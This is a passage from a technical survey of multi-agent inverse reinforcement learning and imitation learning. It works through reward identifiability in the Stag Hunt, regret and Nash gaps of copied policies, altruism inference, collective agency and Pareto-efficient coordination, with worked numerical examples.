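In the Stag Hunt with $\lambda = 1$, a hunter whose partner chooses stag gets a payoff of 2 for stag and 1 for hare, and so chooses stag with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 73 per cent. If the partner chooses hare, the payoffs are 0 for stag and 1 for hare, and the probability of choosing stag falls to 27 per cent. If the two hunters keep revising their choices in turn, in the long run they will both hunt stag 37 per cent of the time, both hunt hare 37 per cent of the time, and make different choices the rest of the time.

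Yu and colleagues call this long-run distribution a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. For games with many steps, they replace an action's immediate reward with its value, which includes future consequences. The equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of actions, so an observer can look for the rewards that make the recordings most likely. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine these probabilities, because it is satisfied both when the two players hunt stag and when they hunt hare. The logistic model also allows for occasional mistakes by the experts.

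But the model still makes an assumption about how the players respond to one another. The hunters in the example make the same choice 73 per cent of the time, although each choice is equally common overall. If they decided independently at the same moment, they would match only half the time, so the model implicitly assumes that players have some means of coordinating.

The long-run distribution usually has no simple formula. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the probability of a joint action with the product of each player's probability given what the others did, known as a pseudolikelihood:

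$$\pi(a \mid s) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s)$$

For ten players with five actions each, this requires comparing 50 individual actions instead of almost 10 million joint ones. The product isn't an accurate probability. For two hunters who both go for stag, it gives $0.73^2$, or 53 per cent, instead of the correct 37 per cent. But Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings grows, there is a solution to maximising the product that approaches the maximum of the correct likelihood.

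The remaining calculations are too large to do exactly, so MA-AIRL approximates them with adversarial training. Each agent has a discriminator of a special form:

$$D_i(s, a) = \frac{e^{f_i(s, a)}}{e^{f_i(s, a)} + q_i(a_i \mid s)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the copy's policy gives to the action, and $f_i$ is a function that the program learns. The discriminator's output is the estimated probability that the behaviour came from an expert. If the copy is perfect, the discriminator again outputs 0.5 for everything, which requires $e^{f_i} = q_i$. For an action that the expert chooses 80 per cent of the time, $f_i$ is then $\ln 0.8$, or about $-0.2$, and for one chosen 20 per cent of the time it is about $-1.6$. So $f_i$ still distinguishes the two actions even though the output is the same for both.

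This function is not yet the reward, because it also reflects how good an action's later consequences are. MA-AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

$$f_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = g_i(s_t, a_t) + \gamma h_i(s_{t+1}) - h_i(s_t)$$

The function $g_i$ estimates the reward. The terms with $h_i$ add a bonus when the agent reaches a promising state and subtract it when the agent leaves. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that adding such bonuses to the agents' rewards leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the true reward includes them. Separating the two functions makes it more likely that these bonuses will be captured by $h_i$ rather than $g_i$.

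### How close are the recovered rewards?

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks, with 200 expert games for each. In the first, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In the second, a speaker had to guide a listener to the right landmark. In the third, keep-away, one agent tried to reach a target while an adversary had to guess the target from the agent's movements and block the way. They gave MA-AIRL no information about which tasks were cooperative.

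On the landmark task, the experts' average return was $-43.2$. MA-AIRL's copies came closer to this, at $-47.5$, than MAGAIL's, at $-52.8$. On the communication task, both methods almost matched the experts. In keep-away, MA-AIRL's adversary reduced its opponent's return to $-7.4$, compared with $-6.8$ when the opponent faced the expert adversary. It played better than the expert but copied it less faithfully, like the gem collectors that outscored their demonstrators.

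The table shows how strongly the learned rewards in keep-away correlated with the true ones.

| Agent | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent seeking the target | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversary | 0.39 | 0.67 |

MA-AIRL's rewards were clearly better, but a correlation of about 0.7 with the true reward leaves about half of its variation unexplained. On the landmark task, the correlation for MAGAIL's rewards started high but fell sharply as training continued, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This fits the explanation that MAGAIL's discriminators become uninformative once imitation succeeds.

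In the cooperative tasks, the separately learned rewards also correlated strongly with one another. This was evidence of shared interests, which the program had not assumed. But the experts in these simulations had learned from exactly the same reward. Animals or people whose interests only partly overlap would be a harder test.

The printed MA-AIRL algorithm estimates each agent's reward from the state and that agent's own action, although the reward in the underlying theory can depend on everyone's actions. This simplification matters for a hunter's reward for going after stag, unless the state already shows what the partner is doing.

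Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid the contest between copies and discriminators. Their method, MAMQL, learns a value for each of an agent's own actions, averaged over what the others are likely to do:

$$\bar{Q}_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\right]$$

As in MA-AIRL, the probability that an agent chooses an action then grows exponentially with the action's value. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so Haynam and colleagues can train these values with an existing single-agent method. But all the agents' policies keep changing during training, and the averages change with them.

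Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on the gem-collecting game, a cooking game in which two players deliver soup, and a simulated crossroads. At the crossroads, four drivers each receive a reward of 2 for reaching their destination and $-4$ for a collision. They all want to avoid collisions, but each would like to go first. Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL did better than earlier multi-agent methods in average reward, efficiency and recovery of the true rewards, often by a factor of two to five or more.

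Averaging over the others' actions also discards information about the reward. Suppose a joint gem is worth 6 to a player if her partner is also standing on one and nothing otherwise, and her partner is there half the time. The average reward for going to the gem is 3, the same as for a player who gets 3 whether or not her partner comes. MAMQL reconstructs rewards for joint actions from such averages, so it needs further assumptions to distinguish a shared interest from a private one.

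### Selfish drivers or considerate ones?

So far, each agent has cared only about its own reward or the group's total. People are often somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to multiply the others' rewards by a number $\alpha$, which represents the agent's altruism, and add them to the agent's own reward. The agent is selfish at $\alpha = 0$ and weights everyone's reward equally at $\alpha = 1$.

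The two roads show why altruism is difficult to infer. When one more driver joins the town road, it becomes more crowded for all the drivers already there, and their extra cost adds up to $kx$ minutes. A driver with altruism $\alpha$ counts part of this cost as his own, so he is indifferent between the roads when

$$10 + kx + \alpha kx = 20$$

At the observed split of $x = 0.5$, this means $k(1 + \alpha) = 20$. The drivers may be selfish and strongly dislike crowding, with $k = 20$ and $\alpha = 0$, or they may be fully altruistic and dislike it half as much, with $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. The individual-level method gave the first answer and the population-level method gave the second, because each assumed a level of altruism in advance.

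Villin and Dimitrakakis (AAMAS 2026) separate an agent's own reward from its altruism by observing it in different groups. The roads can illustrate why this helps. Suppose that one of the drivers shares the road with driverless delivery vans, which lose nothing when it gets crowded, so even an altruist has no reason to keep out of their way. The two explanations then predict different behaviour. If the town road is three quarters full, it feels like 25 minutes to a driver with $k = 20$, who will take the bypass, but like 17.5 minutes to the altruist with $k = 10$, who will take the town road.

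This reasoning works only if the driver's dislike of crowding and his altruism stay the same from one group to the next, which may not be true of someone who is considerate to neighbours but not to strangers. The groups must also differ in what their members want, since a second group of ordinary commuters would only repeat the original observation. The observer must also know, or be able to estimate, what the other members want.

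The driver needs that knowledge too. If he wrongly believed the vans carried impatient passengers, he might give way to them, and an observer who overlooked his mistake would underestimate his altruism. The methods above generally assume that agents respond correctly to one another, as if they already understood the others' aims or habits.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) drops this assumption for teams whose members do not know each other's goals. Its method, MIRL-ToM, models teammates who infer one another's goals from behaviour while they act. "Theory of mind" is the psychological term for the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others.

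Two rescuers enter a building, and one starts checking every room on the left. Her partner may search at random until he realises what she is doing, then move to the right. MIRL-ToM interprets each action in light of what the rescuer could have believed at the time. Assuming that he had known her plan all along would make his early movements look like a weak preference for the left side. An observer therefore has to infer beliefs as well as preferences, because an action that looks selfish may come from someone who would have helped but had not yet understood what his teammate wanted.

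## What can observed group behaviour not determine?

An observer cannot learn everything about a group from its normal behaviour, however many recordings she has. Two hunters who always hunt stag together never show what either would do if the other went for hare. Without seeing those responses, the observer cannot be certain of the hunters' rewards, and an apparently perfect copy of a group can be easy to exploit.

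### Two hunters who always choose stag

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses the Stag Hunt to show that many different rewards can explain the same equilibrium. The table gives a hunter's payoff for each combination of choices.

| Her choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | $A$ | $C$ |
| Hare | $B$ | $D$ |

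In their numerical example, $A$ is 3, $D$ is 1, and $B$ and $C$ are both 0, so hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria.

Suppose the observer only ever sees both hunters choose stag. If this is an equilibrium, neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone, so $A \geq B$. The observer learns nothing about $C$ and $D$, because a hunter receives them only when her partner chooses hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games that fit the same recordings, here called X and Y. Each cell lists the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

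| Choices | True game | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First stag, second hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | -1, 2 |
| First hare, second stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, -1 |
| Both hare | 1, 1 | -1, -1 | -10, -10 |

In game X, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Game Y has equilibria that the true game lacks, in which one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare. Neither gains by switching, because the hare hunter would still get 2 and the stag hunter would drop from -1 to -10.

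The three games lead to different behaviour when the partner changes. If the partner always hunts hare, a hunter in the true game would switch to hare and get 1 instead of 0, but in games X and Y she would keep hunting stag.

A single agent's feasible reward set also contains useless rewards, such as a constant reward. But Freihaut and Ramponi point out that a single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, whereas the equilibria of a game can have very different values. A wrong reward can therefore create strategic situations that the original game did not contain.

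As the group grows, observed behaviour constrains a smaller share of the payoffs. If ten players have five actions each and every player always repeats one action, the equilibrium condition compares only five of each player's almost 10 million payoffs.

In a Markov game, the future matters too. When everyone else acts as observed, the rewards that fit a deterministic equilibrium have the form

$$R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i(s') - L_i(s, a)$$

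Here $V_i$ can be any function of the state, and $L_i$ is what agent $i$ loses by its choice of action, which is zero for the observed action and zero or more for any other. If any other agent departs from the observed behaviour, $R_i$ can be any number. Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula also fixes the reward in those cases, but this must be a mistake, because it would exclude all three games in the table.

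### Learning from hunters who make mistakes

Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the true game. This would exclude games X and Y, but the observer would have to know about equilibria that the hunters never played. Finding even one equilibrium of a general Markov game can be computationally intractable. A game with the same payoff for every outcome would still meet this requirement.

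Their main remedy is to assume, as Yu and colleagues do, that players sometimes choose the worse option. In an entropy-regularised game, each player receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to the entropy of her policy multiplied by a temperature $\tau$. The resulting equilibrium is called a quantal response equilibrium. If the two hunters choose stag with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first hunter's behaviour satisfies

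$$\tau_1 \ln \frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} = p_2 (A - B) - (1 - p_2)(D - C)$$

The right-hand side is the average advantage of stag over hare. Because the partner sometimes hunts hare, $C$ and $D$ now affect what the first hunter does.

In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the hunters choose stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. These figures fit temperatures of 2 and 1 (the paper lists 0.5 and 1, which must be inverse temperatures). The observer then has two equations:

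$$0.89(A - B) - 0.11(D - C) = 2 \ln \frac{0.78}{0.22} \approx 2.53$$

$$0.78(A - B) - 0.22(D - C) = \ln \frac{0.89}{0.11} \approx 2.09$$

The solution is $A - B \approx 3$ and $D - C \approx 1$. This excludes games X and Y, which both make $D - C$ negative. The individual payoffs remain unknown, because adding the same number to $A$ and $B$ leaves $A - B$ unchanged.

This calculation assumes that the hunters have the same payoffs but different temperatures, and that the observer knows both temperatures. If the temperatures were equal, the two hunters would behave identically and supply the same equation twice. The observer must know the temperatures because doubling every payoff and temperature would leave the behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes a way to infer rewards and temperature together in zero-sum games, but it assumes a known overall size for the reward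 parameters.

In general, a player's policy shows only how good each action is on average, given what the others tend to do. If two players have five actions each, one player's policy in a single state gives four equations for her 25 payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward in zero-sum games can be identified up to a constant if it is the sum of one term for each player's action. This assumption removes much of the interdependence, because the immediate advantage of one action over another no longer depends on what the other player does. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also proves identifiability results for entropy-regularised zero-sum games.

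### When is the equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi also write, citing earlier work, that entropy regularisation guarantees a unique equilibrium. This is true of two-player zero-sum games at any positive temperature, but in other games the temperature may have to be high.

Their own Stag Hunt has three equilibria if both hunters have a temperature below about 0.28. At 0.25, for example, both might choose stag almost always, 13 per cent of the time or 3 per cent of the time. At 0.3 there is only one equilibrium, but each hunter then chooses hare only about once in 22,000 hunts. The recordings would contain almost no information about $C$ and $D$, so the original problem would return.

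In Lin and colleagues' version of the stag hunt, hare is worth 1 whatever the partner does and a shared stag is worth 2. The equilibrium is unique only at temperatures of 0.5 or more, where each hunter chooses stag or hare with equal probability. If the hunters reliably hunt stag together, their temperature must be below 0.5, and reliably hunting hare together must also be an equilibrium.

An observer can still use the equations above, because they hold at every quantal response equilibrium. Uniqueness matters when she wants to predict behaviour in a new situation, because if there are several equilibria, knowing the correct reward is not enough to predict which one the hunters will reach.

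### How much data would be enough?

Freihaut and Ramponi measure errors in the inferred rewards by their effect on behaviour. They use the Nash gap, which is the most that any single agent could gain by deviating from a learned joint policy $\hat{\pi}$:

$$\text{Nash gap}(\hat{\pi}) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'} \left( V_i^{(\pi_i', \hat{\pi}_{-i})} - V_i^{\hat{\pi}} \right)$$

For deterministic equilibria, they prove that the number of samples needed to keep this gap below $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

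$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |\mathcal{S}| \prod_{i=1}^{n} |\mathcal{A}_i|}{(1 - \gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ is the number of actions available to agent $i$. Halving the permitted gap quadruples the number of samples.

The action counts are multiplied because the program has to learn where every joint action leads. It uses a simulator to try each one equally often in every state. Each additional player with five actions therefore makes the bound five times as large. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better one might need fewer samples, although Freihaut and Ramponi note that worst-case bounds for learning a Nash equilibrium grow in the same way.

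For two-player entropy-regularised games, the bound also contains the factor $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the bound becomes 10,000 times as large.

More samples of the same behaviour may not help distinguish between explanations of it. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a wildlife park half the time, and a poacher's payoff for hunting there averages 1. He may get 4 when the rangers are away and lose 2 when they are present, or he may get 1 regardless. If he can get 0 in the south, a permanent patrol in the north would make him move south in the first case but not in the second.

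Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that this kind of uncertainty can persist however long the rangers watch. In some games, whichever patrol policy the rangers start with, an algorithm that sees responses to only that policy cannot guarantee a better than even chance that its next policy will be close to the best.

The proposed solution is to vary the patrols deliberately, much as Amin and Singh would move the walls of a maze. The rangers' loss then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. This assumes that the poacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that his choices follow a logistic rule.

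A researcher studying recorded matches cannot choose the opponents, but ordinary changes in who plays may help, just as seeing a driver in different groups can help reveal how altruistic he is. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which observing each agent in two groups is enough to recover its own reward up to a constant.

### Matching the experts' returns

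A program that only imitates a group also lacks information about responses that never occurred. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a mediator, such as a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by imitating an earlier version of itself. Drivers may follow or deviate from its recommendations.

Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected return if everyone follows the recommendations $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma, \phi_i)$ its return if it alone deviates according to some rule $\phi_i$. With $\sigma_E$ for the expert's recommendations, Tang and colleagues define

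$$\text{value gap} = \max_i \left( J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma) \right)$$

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \left( J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma) \right)$$

$$\text{regret gap} = \text{regret}(\sigma) - \text{regret}(\sigma_E)$$

If the value gap is zero, no agent does worse under the new mediator as long as everyone obeys. The regret gap measures how much the incentive to disobey has grown. If there is no mediator and the agents choose their actions independently, the regret is the Nash gap.

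In a simplified version of Tang and colleagues' counterexample, two players with opposing interests play for 100 steps. In the recordings, they follow a path where neither gains anything. Player 1 could leave this path on the first step and take a point from player 2 on every later step, until player 2 made a blocking move that sent them both back. The expert player 2 would block immediately, so player 1 has no reason to leave.

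The recordings contain no blocking move because player 1 never leaves the path. A copy of player 2 can therefore match every recorded action and still fail to block. The value gap is zero, but player 1 can now gain 99 points by leaving the path. In Tang and colleagues' own example, the regret gap also grows in proportion to the length of the game.

The gain from any deviation can be split into three parts:

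$$\begin{aligned} J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma) = {} & \left[ J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma_E, \phi_i) \right] \\ & + \left[ J_i(\sigma_E, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma_E) \right] \\ & + \left[ J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma) \right] \end{aligned}$$

Ordinary imitation reduces only the bottom line, the difference in returns when every agent follows its recommendations. The learner cannot change the middle line, which is the agent's gain from deviating under the expert's recommendations. In the example, both of these lines are zero, and all 99 points come from the top line, which compares how the copy and the expert respond to the deviation.

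Practising in a simulator can show where a deviation leads, but not what the expert would have done there. Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that get this missing information in different ways.

MALICE requires the expert to visit every state with some minimum probability. It gives more weight to errors in states that would become more common after a deviation. If a state accounts for 0.1 per cent of the recordings but half of the time after a deviation, MALICE multiplies the weight of an error there by 500.

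BLADES requires an expert that it can query. It simulates deviations and collects the expert's recommendations in the resulting states, so it is a version of DAgger in which agents may deviate. With either algorithm, the regret gap grows in proportion to the imitation error and the length of the game if the expert can recover from a single deviation with limited loss.

Both algorithms have to consider every permitted deviation by every agent. With ten states and two actions, an agent has $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible rules for when to disobey. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

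### The limits of fixed recordings

In the blocking example, a copy that knew the game's transitions could find the move that leads back to the recorded path. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a zero-sum game in which this knowledge does not help. Each combination of actions in a critical state leads to a different place, and the copy cannot tell from the transitions which response the expert would have chosen.

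For every algorithm limited to fixed recordings, there is provably a game like this in which its expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1 - \gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 10, the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step forever. The result holds even with unlimited recordings of the equilibrium.

Not every game is this hard. Freihaut and colleagues prove an upper bound for behaviour cloning that depends on a concentrability coefficient. This coefficient measures how much more often a state occurs when one player exploits the copy of the other than in the recordings. If the coefficient rises from 2 to 100, the same guarantee requires 2,500 times as many recordings. If a player can reach a state that never appears in the recordings, the coefficient may be infinite, in which case the bound provides no guarantee.

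Querying the expert removes this dependence on the recordings. Freihaut and colleagues' algorithm MAIL-BRO needs a program that can find the best response to any policy. MURMAIL avoids this need by training an opponent to seek out states where the copy differs most from the expert. However, halving the Nash gap multiplies the bound on the number of queries by 16 for MAIL-BRO and 256 for MURMAIL. In their experiments, cloning was more efficient in some games with a finite coefficient, but only MURMAIL reduced the gap when the coefficient was infinite.

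*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that if the experts visit every state and the copies match how often each joint action occurs in each state, the copies must have the experts' policies, so the Nash gap is zero. Matching only how often each state occurs can fail badly, even in a cooperative game. In the paper's example, the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step, but copies that visit the three states just as often earn -1. A heat map of players' positions has the same weakness, because it does not show what they did in each place.

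When the match is only approximate, it is hard to tell how exploitable the copies are. Bergerault and colleagues show that finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the game is fully known. They do prove a simple upper bound for experts with dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do:

$$\text{Nash gap} \leq \frac{2n\, \varepsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1 - \gamma)^2}$$

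Here $n$ is the number of players and $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning error, on a scale from 0 to 2. With rewards between -1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01, the bound is 4 for two players. For ten players it is 20, which is the largest possible gap, so the bound is uninformative.

Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound from games with dominant strategies, a strong assumption, to games where small errors by the other players change a player's best response only slightly. In Freihaut and Ramponi's Stag Hunt, a hunter should choose stag as long as her partner does so more than a quarter of the time, so a copy that occasionally hunts hare by mistake would not give her a reason to switch.

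### Learning from similar situations

These impossibility results assume that an unrecorded state is completely unfamiliar. A soccer defender can often respond sensibly to a new arrangement of players because it resembles ones they have seen. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies when a program can do the same.

The analysis assumes a linear Markov game, in which known features describe each player's situation and action. When the other players follow the expert policies, a player's expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. The expert's policy must also be a logistic policy in these features, or a limit of increasingly deterministic ones. The coefficient that determines how many recordings behavioural cloning needs then depends on unfamiliar features instead of unfamiliar states,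 so it can be much smaller.

Good features may be hard to find. Viano and colleagues tested cloning on a race between two agents on a 3-by-3 grid. The cloned policies fitted the training data perfectly but remained exploitable when they used a separate feature for every state and action, or features based on relative positions. The Nash gap fell to zero when the features came from a linear neural network.

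Their interactive algorithm works without complete recordings or such well-chosen features. It explores what an opponent could do against each expert, queries the expert for a response, and then clones the responses. The bound on the number of queries depends on the number of features rather than the number of states, and halving the Nash gap only quadruples the bound.

Viano and colleagues also built a version with neural networks for Connect Four, a game that the first player can always win. When each copy played first against an opponent trained to exploit it, the interactive copy won 21 per cent of games and the cloned copy won none. Against the weakest opponent, the interactive copy won 97 per cent and the cloned copy 54 per cent. The interactive copy was still far from perfect, even though its expert was a program that could supply the best move in any position. No such program exists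 for a flock of pigeons or a professional soccer team.

### Where deviations matter

Uncertainty about rewards affects every kind of group, including homogeneous swarms such as the three spins. For a cooperative team, the observer may be able to assume that the recorded behaviour is the best possible. If the two hunters are such a team, hunting stag together must be worth at least as much as any other combination, but this does not show whether hunting hare together would be an equilibrium.

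The number of joint actions grows with the size of the team, which is a problem whenever the reward depends on what everyone does. A homogeneous swarm with a local reward largely avoids this problem, because its reward function does not become more complicated as the swarm grows.

The regret gap matters only if members can choose to deviate. An engineer who controls every robot in a swarm can focus on the value gap. Tang and colleagues show that the usual guarantees of single-agent methods still hold for the value gap.

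Members of a fully cooperative team also cannot gain by deviating if the experts achieve the highest possible team return and the copies match it. If the experts are at a worse equilibrium, a member of the copied team might gain by deviating, but the whole team would share that gain.

A shared reward function does not give a swarm the same protection, because its members may still gain at one another's expense, as when birds compete for the middle of the flock. If a copied policy advised human drivers instead of controlling robots, its designer would have to consider whether some drivers could do better by ignoring the advice.

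Outsiders can exploit a copied group even when all its members cooperate. If attackers could react to Le and colleagues' simulated defenders, they might succeed with a run that the real defenders would have stopped and that recorded attackers therefore never tried.

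## When does a group's behaviour show a goal of the group itself?

Defenders who stop an attack may share a goal, or each may be doing her own job in a way that happens to work. Neither of the 2017 methods can distinguish these cases, because neither infers a goal of the whole group. Šošić and colleagues assign a reward to each agent, but the birds' rewards don't simply add up to a goal of the flock, since birds that each pursue their own reward may leave the flock worse off. Le and colleagues assume that the defenders are working together, and learn who does what.

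### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

People often talk about groups as if they were individuals, for example when they say a country wants cheaper oil. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for when this is justified. By this test, a group is a collective agent if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as a rational pursuit of some goal. The members don't need a leader or even the same objectives. The paper's main concern is that simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has individually.

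The predictions have to hold when conditions change. Suppose soccer no longer had its offside rule, which lets defenders leave attackers in an illegal position by stepping forward. Defenders who were only following a drill would keep stepping forward, while those who wanted to prevent goals would drop back. Recordings made under the old rule might look the same in both cases.

Jørgensen and colleagues represent such situations as causal games, which are diagrams with nodes for decisions, chance events and payoffs, and arrows showing which nodes affect which. Their version also has a node for the mechanism behind each of these, such as the policy behind a decision. Arrows between the mechanisms show who would adopt a new policy if another mechanism changed. If the defenders want to prevent goals, an arrow runs from the rules of the game to their policies.

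The group is a collective agent if a simpler diagram, with one decision-maker in place of several, gives the same predictions. This relationship between a detailed model and a simple one is called causal abstraction. It needs a translation $\tau$ from detailed outcomes to simple ones, and a translation $\omega$ from changes in the detailed model to changes in the simple one. For every change $x$ under consideration,

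$$\tau(\text{outcomes of the detailed model after } x) = \text{outcomes of the simple model after } \omega(x)$$

A shared aim is not enough to meet this condition. The two defenders' choice between pressing the ball and holding back has the same payoffs as one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples. If each defender gives a best response to the other, both may hold back, but a single agent controlling both would always make them press. These two models predict different behaviour, so the defenders are not a collective agent. They would be if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to her choice.

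Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be an agent that adapts its policy if none of its members would ever change their own policies, whatever happened to the payoffs or the environment. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group acts. The simulated particles in the flocking experiment follow their rule regardless of the consequences, so by this standard their flock has no goal of its own, even though IRL can assign every particle a reward for alignment.

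An observer must also exclude empty goals, such as a utility that is the same for every outcome. Like a constant reward in IRL, such a utility fits anything a team does and so predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings. This excludes a team that never adapts, but taken literally it does not exclude the constant utility. If a team responded to the new offside rule by standing in a circle, it would count as non-trivial, and a constant utility would still fit its behaviour. The observer therefore has to rule out constant utilities separately.

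### A goal that neither part has

An actor-critic system is a reinforcement learning program with two parts. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Jørgensen and colleagues' version, the actor's payoff is the critic's prediction, and the critic's payoff rises as its squared error falls. Neither payoff is the reward, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue the reward.

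Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states, also 0 and 1. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of getting a reward in each state. An accurate critic predicts

$$q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

In one example, action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The probability of reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The predicted probability of reward is therefore 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

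A single agent that maximised the reward directly would choose the same action in both cases, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for any values of the four probabilities. The single agent is therefore a valid abstraction of the system. This explains why the system has an incentive to influence the state, although a standard analysis of the actor and the critic separately suggests that neither has one.

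The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are accurate for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. The critic's payoff does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the prediction for the chosen action. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.1 for action 1 in the original example, the actor would keep choosing action 0 and the critic would never correct this error. Both parts would still be giving a best response, but the system would no longer maximise the reward. The system therefore has the goal when its critic is accurate, but not at every equilibrium between the two parts.

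### Countries as voters' agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also examined how voting rules affect whether a country behaves like an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. A citizen of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_i = a_i q_c - b_i q_c^2 - d_i Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q$ is the world's. Polluting brings benefits at first, but they level off, and everyone dislikes the world's total. The researchers then reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, $a_i$, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

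The simple model replaces the citizens of each country with a single agent that has a utility of the same form, written with capital letters. Its best response is

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

The researchers estimated $D_c/B_c$ from how a country responded when only foreigners' preferences changed. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to predict $A_c/B_c$ for each country, and tested it on another 500. The table compares the model's average error with that of a baseline that ignores the changes.

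| Voting rule | Countries as agents | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The country is then exactly the kind of agent assumed, and it can have a goal that none of its citizens has. Leaving aside the world's total, if half the citizens prefer a level of 4 and half prefer 6, with equal values of $b_i$, the country aims for 5.

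The result for median voting looks nearly as good, but the test is weaker than it seems because for any possible outcome there is a value of $A_c/B_c$ that fits. For example, if $D_c/B_c$ is 0.1 and the world's total is 20, a value of 10 explains why the country emits 3, and a value of 18 would explain why it emits 7. The network can output a new value after each change to any of the 1,000 citizens, so a country that set its pollution by an arbitrary formula would pass as long as the network could learn the formula. A test that let $A_c/B_c$ depend only on the preferences of the country's own citizens would be more informative.

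With a random dictator, the country follows the wishes of one citizen picked by lot. The model did worse than the baseline, but no prediction of a single level could do well, because the outcome depends on the draw. Each dictator acts rationally, but the country has no stable goal from one draw to the next.

The framework is for checking a proposed goal rather than finding one. It also requires knowing how the group would respond to changes, which recordings of ordinary behaviour may not show. Jørgensen and colleagues leave extending IRL to groups at different levels of abstraction for future work.

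### Do the drones make the best of a shared limit?

An economist can test whether a shopper is maximising some utility by comparing purchases at different prices. In *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) apply this idea to a group of drones tracked by radar. They consider the drones coordinated if their joint behaviour is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no drone could do better without another doing worse. A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto-efficient, as in the example of the two defenders who both hold back.

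At each time $t$, the radar has settings $\alpha_t$ and drone $i$ manoeuvres according to $\beta_t^i$, both lists of positive numbers. The drones must keep their total visibility, $\alpha_t^\top \sum_i \beta_t^i$, at or below 1 so that the radar cannot track the group too precisely. This limit works like a budget, with $\alpha_t$ as the prices and $\beta_t^i$ as the quantities that drone $i$ buys. A coordinated group divides the budget to maximise a weighted sum of the drones' utilities.

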